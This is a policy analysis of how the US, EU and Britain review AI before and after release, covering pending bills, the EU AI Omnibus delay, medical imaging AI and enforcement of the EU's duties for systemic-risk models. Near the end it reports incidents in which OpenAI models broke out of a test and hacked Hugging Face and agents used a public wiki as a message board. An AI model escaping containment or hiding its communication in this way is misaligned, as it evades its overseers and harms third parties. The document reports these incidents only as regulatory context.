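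Another bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, though they would not have to pass the tests. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would make companies build a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would help after a release had gone wrong, but not with open-weight models that others had already copied.

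A Senate draft reported in September would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and in return would override state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A bill with that effect would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

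None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month to go, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help these bills because nearly all their sponsors are Democrats. The bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and so far Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three main bills.

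## Checks on high-risk products before sale, and Europe's postponement of them

The bills before Congress concern the most capable models, while most of the EU's AI Act deals with AI sold for a particular job, such as ranking job applicants or reading X-rays. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. This rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it six days before that date.

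### How conformity assessment works

A system can be high-risk because its purpose falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit, policing and border control. The other possible reason is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU safety laws already require an independent body to assess, as with many medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a marked-up text of the whole Act as it now stands.

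An imaginary company with 40 staff sells a CV-screening tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the top 50. The company first has to classify the tool. Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only convert CVs into a common format. But it never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on how well they are likely to perform is profiling.

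The company must then meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Work out how the tool could harm applicants, for instance by marking down career breaks, and reduce those risks |
| 10 | Use suitable data | Check that past hiring data represents the people who will apply, and look for bias |
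| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Record the design, data and test results in enough detail for an authority to judge them |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Make it possible to trace a disputed score |
| 13 | Inform users | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it performs badly |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Let recruiters understand a score and overrule it |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Test the tool against errors and tricks, such as hidden text that raises a CV's score |

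These requirements leave a lot to judgement. Suppose the company tests the tool on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool shortlists 600 men and 400 women, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. The company has to look for gaps like this and act on bias that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not say how large a gap is acceptable. (American regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.) Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply more of the detail. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply.

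The company then assesses the system itself. Its staff check the documentation, the development process and the quality management system against the Act, and they do not have to show the result to anyone before launch. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can require a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Even a biometrics provider can assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards. A notified body can examine the training data and ask for further tests.

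The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in a public EU database. After launch it has to monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Discrimination can count as a serious incident. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a small company the lower figure applies. With a turnover of €5 million, this company would risk a fine of up to €150,000.

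Nobody outside the company has to check anything before the CV tool launches, so its conformity assessment is not pre-release review. It still belongs at level 4 of the five-level scale, because a regulator can order a non-compliant tool off the market.

### From proposal to postponement

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament voted for its own amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators hoped to reach a deal in late April but missed that target because they disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's final vote on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on 29 June. The regulation came into force on 27 July.

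It moved the start of the high-risk rules for listed uses, including CV screening, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards and guidance were ready, with these two dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so if the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless the EU passes another delay.

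According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus left the existing bans and the separate duties on general-purpose models in force. It also left alone two duties that have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and users of AI must label deepfakes. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they decide are exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but reduced the amount of information companies must provide.

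The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. On 2 December 2026 it became illegal to sell an AI system designed to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system not designed for this if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore be illegal to sell if its filters are too weak. The ban applies to systems already on sale, but it does not require an outside check before release.

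One less noticed change does create such a check. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to assess these systems before sale when the Act calls for a third-party assessment. A frontier developer that built a facial recognition service on its own model and needed an outside assessment would have to go to the Commission instead of choosing a notified body. Few products are likely to meet all these conditions.

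Other changes reduce the number of systems covered or the work needed to comply. AI in machinery is exempt from most of the Act and will come under equivalent requirements in the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Software that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets now get some of the relief once reserved for smaller firms, such as simpler documentation.

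### The case for delay, and the objections

The official reason for the postponement is that neither companies nor governments were ready. According to the European Union's regulation, late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, put the start of the rules at risk and threatened to raise costs significantly. The recitals that give these reasons contain no figures for the missing standards and authorities or for the extra cost. But the standards and the authorities were both well behind schedule. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025, and member states were supposed to name their authorities by August that year.

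This is a good reason to delay the technical requirements. A small company that had to prove in August 2026 that its tool was "accurate" would have had to guess what an inspector would accept. But some of the postponed duties do not depend on technical standards. An employer can tell applicants that it uses software to help judge them, and a provider can enter its product in a database, without knowing how anyone will measure accuracy. The EU could have kept those duties on the original timetable.

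After drafts leaked in November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter against the wider digital package, which also proposed to loosen data protection rules. They called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That claim is hard to defend for the AI Omnibus alone, because it delays most of the high-risk rules without repealing them and adds two bans.

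The critics have a stronger case on systems already in use. The Act's high-risk rules will not apply to a system put on the market before the new deadline unless its design changes significantly. This exemption existed before, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to use it. The Omnibus also clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model, not just individual copies. If the imaginary company sells its first licence on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without an assessment, while a competitor that launches an identical tool a day later has to meet every requirement.

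Two things limit the harm from the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, a deadline already in the original Act. AI products also change often, so many will lose the exemption when their makers redesign them. But a company might put off an improvement, including one that makes the tool fairer, to avoid having to comply.

### What protects people in the meantime

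Job applicants in the EU still have some protection. Employers may not discriminate, whether or not they use software to choose whom to hire. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance applies the ban to job candidates too.

Data protection law may be more useful. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A rejected job applicant could make the same argument about a CV score that determines who gets an interview.

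These laws mostly help after the harm has happened. The applicant has to suspect that the software was unfair, then find evidence of a pattern that only the employer or provider can see. Articles 10 to 12 would require the provider to look for that pattern and keep the records that would reveal it. Providers can skip this work until December 2027, although careful ones will do it anyway to avoid being sued.

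People physically injured by AI are better protected. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. They allow compensation for injury and damaged property, but not for losing out on a job. Older laws, which the Omnibus did not suspend, also require AI in medical devices to pass a check before sale.

### One imaging tool in three markets

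Medical devices are the best basis for comparing the three jurisdictions, because all three review AI medical devices before sale. The Australian company Harrison.ai makes Annalise Enterprise, software that analyses chest X-rays and brain scans.

| | Check before sale for imaging software of this kind | Main changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A notified body reviews the software and its maker | AI Act requirements for devices postponed to August 2028 |
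| United States | The FDA reviews each new use | Some decision-support and wellness software freed from review, but not imaging software |
| Britain | Usually none of its own, because it accepts the EU's certificate | Stricter monitoring after sale, and a proposal to accept EU certificates indefinitely |

Under the EU's device rules, software that helps doctors diagnose disease is in class IIa or higher, so its maker cannot certify it alone. A notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews the technical and clinical evidence. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate, and the maker can then apply the CE mark.

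From August 2028, the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the device rules and taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act (European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025)). Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, notes that Parliament and the Council decided against taking devices out in the deal of 7 May 2026. The Commission can still remove individual AI Act requirements that the device rules already cover at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to say which ones.

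Finding enough assessors may be difficult. The EU has extended the transition to its current device rules several times because notified bodies could not keep up, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. The Omnibus lets existing device assessors check AI requirements for now, but they must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. That leaves national authorities about six months to process the applications before the duties begin. Annalise Enterprise is already on sale, so it will not need the AI assessment unless its design changes significantly.

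In the United States the same product needs FDA clearance, and the company must apply again to add a new use. The FDA received the application for one version on 28 November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later as triage software, which flags urgent scans so that radiologists look at them sooner (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* found a median of 170.5 days for ordinary applications of this type in the following quarter.

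Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that this system holds back American patients. The company describes tools that check for more than 100 findings at once and are already in routine use elsewhere. Its nine American clearances cover only 13 findings. On this evidence, American review of imaging AI is stricter than European review, contrary to what the "innovation-first" label implies. But the company has an interest in the comparison, and a tool that reports more findings isn't necessarily better for patients.

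In October 2025 the company petitioned the FDA to let firms with an existing clearance launch certain new radiology software without another review, relying instead on monitoring and training after sale. The agency refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said success with one product does not show that a company will develop the next one properly. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice the software's errors. If a program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell whether the mark is correct without a biopsy.

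Most of the public comments opposed the petition too. RSNA, a radiologists' society, warned that imaging AI can fail without anyone noticing, by missing a tumour or delaying a diagnosis, whereas an ordinary device would visibly break down. The American College of Radiology worried that companies with little experience of the rules might decide for themselves that they qualified for the exemption, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

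For one category of this software, the FDA had put every application over several years on hold to ask for more information, and the problems always included the product's testing or performance. The FDA took this as evidence that review was necessary, even for experienced companies. Harrison.ai said it showed that the agency was asking for the wrong evidence. This record doesn't settle the argument, because a hold means only that an application fell short of the FDA's standard. It would help to know how often companies responded by fixing a real flaw in the product, and how often they only supplied more paperwork.

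Part of the disagreement is about rare conditions. If a condition appears in one X-ray in 1,000, a company needs about 100,000 X-rays to find 100 examples for a test. Repeating this for dozens of rare conditions would be very expensive, but without such tests nobody knows how often the software misses them. The FDA suggested that companies make more use of predetermined change control plans, in which it approves a set of future updates in advance. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale.

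### What the FDA no longer reviews

The FDA did narrow its oversight of other kinds of software in January 2026. It issued new guidance on general wellness products and on clinical decision support (software that gives doctors recommendations about patients). *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the changes reduced the range of products that need authorisation before sale, and that the agency made them without asking for public comment. A day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (Sheppard Mullin, 2026).

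The guidance works within limits that Congress set in 2016. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists four conditions that decision-support software must meet to escape device regulation:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients
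- it lets those professionals review the basis for each recommendation themselves

Annalise Enterprise fails the first condition, so the FDA could not have exempted it through this guidance. The main change is to the third condition. The FDA used to say that software should offer doctors a list of options, and it counted a program that gave a single answer as a device. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against a single-answer program if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. A program that reads a patient's record and recommends the one suitable drug, with its reasons, may therefore reach hospitals without review. A program that predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours still needs review, though FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* criticizes the FDA for not saying how long a prediction period would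 be acceptable.

The change relies heavily on doctors to catch mistakes. That may work when the software cites a clinical guideline and the doctor has time to read it. It is less likely to work when the doctor is busy and has seen the program get the last 200 cases right. In the radiology decision three months later, the FDA refused to assume that professionals would notice errors. The two positions are compatible, since a doctor can check a drug recommendation against a guideline more easily than a shadow on a scan, but they differ only in degree.

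So far the new guidance has not visibly reduced the number of AI devices the FDA reviews. Innolitics counted 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, 59 of them for radiology, compared with 91 authorisations a year earlier. But these figures cannot show how many products now skip review, because companies do not have to tell the FDA about products that do not need authorisation.

### Britain's reliance on other regulators

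Britain has its own device rules, but about 90% of devices there rely on the EU's CE mark instead, according to Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026). More than 40 National Health Service trusts use Harrison.ai's software. The company does not say how it entered the British market, but it most likely used the CE mark.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had planned to accept devices certified under the EU's current rules only until June 2030, but in February 2026 it proposed to accept them indefinitely. Mondaq's *MHRA launches targeted consultation on indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* explains that makers would still have to register with the MHRA and follow its rules on monitoring devices after sale, but no British body would check the device again. The consultation on the proposal closed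 in April, and the MHRA does not appear to have announced a final decision.

The agency also wants to use approvals from Australia, Canada and the United States. MHRA (2026) expected the necessary legislation to take effect in 2027, and MHRA (2025) had said the new routes would include software. This would spare companies a second review and save a small regulator a lot of work. It would also make British patients more dependent on decisions in which Britain has no say. If the EU weakened its device rules, the MHRA would have to accept the lower standard or stop recognising the certificates that most of its market depends on. Relying on EU approvals can also raise standards, because from August 2028 many AI devices with a CE mark will also have met the AI Act's requirements.

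Britain has put more of its own effort into monitoring products after sale. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to watch for problems and report them. An independent commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations in September 2026, and MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44. On the same day the agency opened applications for a new round of its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to test ways of regulating AI devices. This round will focus on monitoring products already in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

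Monitoring can find problems that no test before sale would reveal, such as a drop in accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner. But it is a weaker safeguard than a check before sale, because someone has to notice the missed tumours, which may take months or years, and trace them to the software.

All three systems also have a gap, because whether device law applies to a product depends on what its maker says it is for. A company that sells software to detect collapsed lungs has to prove that it works, but the developer of a general chatbot usually does not, even if doctors upload X-rays to it, as long as the developer does not promote it for diagnosis. Any check on the chatbot before release has to come from rules for general-purpose AI.

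## The European Union's duties for the most capable models, and how they are enforced

The EU's rules for the models behind chatbots have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Omnibus did not postpone them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Articles 51, 52 and 55 of the AI Act add safety duties for models with systemic risk.

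### What the AI Act requires

A model usually enters this category by exceeding the Act's compute threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, but the Commission decides. Unlike the American review framework, the category includes open-weight models.

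Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. Developers can calculate compute before training starts, so the Commission should often hear about a model before it is finished.

Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce any systemic risks to the EU
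- report serious incidents, and possible fixes, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft

The article does not specify how much risk is too much or how many days count as undue delay. It also allows a developer to do all the testing itself. The Commission left these details to a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025.

### What the Code of Practice adds

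Independent experts led the drafting of the Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Each signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will test its models, which levels of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add at each level. The framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or shut down a model. The American order of June 2026 selects models for review only by their cyber capability.

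For each model, the company also writes a Model Report with the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this report as due at the AI Office before the model goes on the market. The Code generally requires this, but it lets a company acting in good faith send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

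Suppose a developer realises on 1 March 2027 that its next training run will pass the threshold, and plans to release the model on 1 October. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it does so on that day, it has until 12 April to complete its framework. The Model Report is due by 1 October, but if the developer submits an interim report first, the AI Office might not see the full version until 22 October, three weeks after the model's release.

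The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own staff. It gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. This requirement is the only part of the EU's system that routinely calls for review before release. A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators, and it can release the model even if they advise against it.

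After release, the company has to watch for serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The deadline for the first report is a matter of days and depends on the harm.

| What the model caused or probably caused | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

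The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Code gives companies less time to report a serious cybersecurity breach than California's law does, but more time when lives are in immediate danger.

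Developers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models that were on the market before August 2025. For later models, they have had to comply from the day of release.

### Who signed

Most large Western developers signed the code of practice. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it.

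Meta must still comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. It has to show the Commission by other means that it evaluates its models and reduces their risks. The Commission also warned in its 2025 guidelines that companies that did not sign the Code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they work.

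Following the Code of Practice is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, according to the Code's text as published by the Future of Life Institute. The AI Office could accept that a signatory had carried out every step and still find that it had tested a model too lightly. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore overstates the protection that signing gives when it says regulators will assume that a company following the Code meets the Act's requirements.

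### Why this is not an approval system

A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. It chooses its own risk levels, judges its own evidence and sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision. The AI Office does not have to answer, and the developer can release the model without a reply. Even a company that the Commission suspects of breaking the law can release a model unless the Commission acts to stop it.

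The system is therefore at level 4 of the five-level scale, one level below the approval the MONITOR Act would require in the United States.

This reliance on developers worries some supporters of the Act. In November 2026 several European research and advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including how much compute a developer used and how its models scored in tests. The criticism is fair, because a Model Report may be honest and still rest on a weak test, and EU officials reading it could not tell without running a better one.

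### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the powers listed in the table. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

| Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
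|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It must give its purpose and a deadline |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so | Documents have not settled whether the developer complies, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
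| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Impose urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market | A risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer | The developer must have a chance to reply first |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (summarized in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million. A developer with €100 million in turnover would risk up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

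The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they are testing, since a developer that could see the questions might adjust the model to pass.

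The Commission's powers are weak where they matter most, in requiring safeguards against systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover paperwork, copyright and representatives, but the same clause does not mention Article 55. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. It could fine a developer for breaking Article 55, or restrict the model, without an evaluation. But the ordinary remedy for an unsafe model depends on the Commission's ability to test it.

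In an emergency the Commission could use interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention these, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the Act does not contain. The implementing regulation also sets no date on which the measures lapse. The American directive that kept Fable offline in June had no end date either, although the EU at least requires initial evidence of a legal breach.

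### Can the Commission test a model before release?

Article 55 makes the developer responsible for evaluating a model before release. Some reports, such as Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, instead list this evaluation among the EU's new powers. The Commission has encouraged this impression. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy, said correctly that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on the EU market.

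The European Commission's *Article 92* does not specify when an evaluation can take place. But it applies to "general-purpose AI models", and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market (Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* prints the definition with the article). Recital 97, an explanatory passage, repeats the exclusion and adds that the duties apply once the model is on the market (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7*, 2024). On a plain reading, Article 92 does not cover a model that only its developer has used.

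However, one can reasonably argue that the Commission can act before a model's release. The duties to notify the Commission and assess risks begin before then, and it would be odd if officials could not check whether a developer was carrying them out. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market also implies that it can act before launch. But that power could be narrower, applying to models that are already on sale in the United States and about to arrive in Europe, and so are no longer just research projects.

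No court has decided the question. Even if the Commission won, Article 92 would let it evaluate only a particular model for a stated reason, after consulting a board of member states. It does not provide for testing every frontier model before launch.

For now, early access depends on developers' consent, as in the United States. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by June 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

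### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

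On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers but did not name them. One set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. Some leading developers were apparently not on the first list. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained this by saying the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

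The Commission's tone hardened after more incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

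By October the dialogue with the two largest developers had become formal. Virkkunen said in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic were insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

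In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had announced no formal evaluation of any model, no order under Article 93 and no fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must gather evidence before it can act. Each request also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years, so it could still fine the companies later.

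### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

The incidents that prompted the questions happened while the companies were testing their models, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

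An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument about a model that never goes on sale, because the exclusion for research does not depend on how well a company contains its experiments. But once a developer releases a model, it must assess the risks, and an earlier escape is relevant evidence. The Commission could then ask how the developer took the escape into account, without having to claim that the escape itself broke the Act. This would not help with a dangerous model that a company kept for internal use, which is a gap in the law.

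### Staff, and the company blog

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament in June that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The counts of 36 and "over 40" may differ because they were made on different dates or in different ways.

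By a rough estimate, the unit's 36 staff could examine the leading models if they did little else. If six of them spent 20 working days on each model, the unit could evaluate about six a month, roughly three times the rate at which American developers released frontier models in the spring of 2026. But they may also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and analyse answers from companies with far more employees working on the same questions. The Commission can hire outside experts and plans to add evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, by 2027. Until then, it will probably have to choose a few models to examine closely.

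The AI Office also depends on companies to report what has gone wrong. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

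The complaint may be too harsh about this incident. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived around the time of the blog post or after it. The AI Office also could not have demanded anything in July, because its powers began in August.

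A later case gives Benifei's point more support. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from the company, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting duty worked. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If the incident was serious enough to count under Article 55 and the company waited that long to report it, the delay would be hard to defend.

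### The objections from industry and from Washington

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, it argued mainly that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. This argument has some merit. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, for example, but the Code normally requires them. Once companies sign a voluntary code, officials may treat its extra steps as the minimum for everyone. Meta can still refuse those steps and defend its own methods, though, which it could not do if the Act required them.

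Google signed the Code but warned that the rules could slow the release of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Trade secrets are at risk because Model Reports describe how the most valuable models work and where they are weak. Under the Code, companies need to publish at most a summary of each report, which keeps some of these details from competitors, but the AI Office receives the full version. The Act binds officials and outside experts to confidentiality, but a breach of the AI Office's systems could still do great damage.

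In the same month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The EU later delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. The difference is defensible, because technical standards for high-risk systems were missing, whereas developers of general-purpose models already had a Code and a year without enforcement in which to prepare.

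The duties probably add only modest costs for the companies they cover, several of which published safety frameworks and tested their models for dangerous abilities before the Code existed. The cost is harder to judge for a smaller European developer that passes the compute threshold for the first time, because it has to build a testing team and find outside evaluators. The Code allows smaller companies to follow simpler procedures.

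In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The two later threats concerned the EU's digital rules in general, not Article 55 specifically.

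The enforcement powers took effect on time despite the pressure. It is harder to tell whether the pressure has made the Commission more cautious in using them, since a regulator with a new law and a small staff would probably have started with written questions anyway. The American objection became somewhat less persuasive in June 2026, when the US government forced two models off the market with less procedure than the EU's ordinary powers require.

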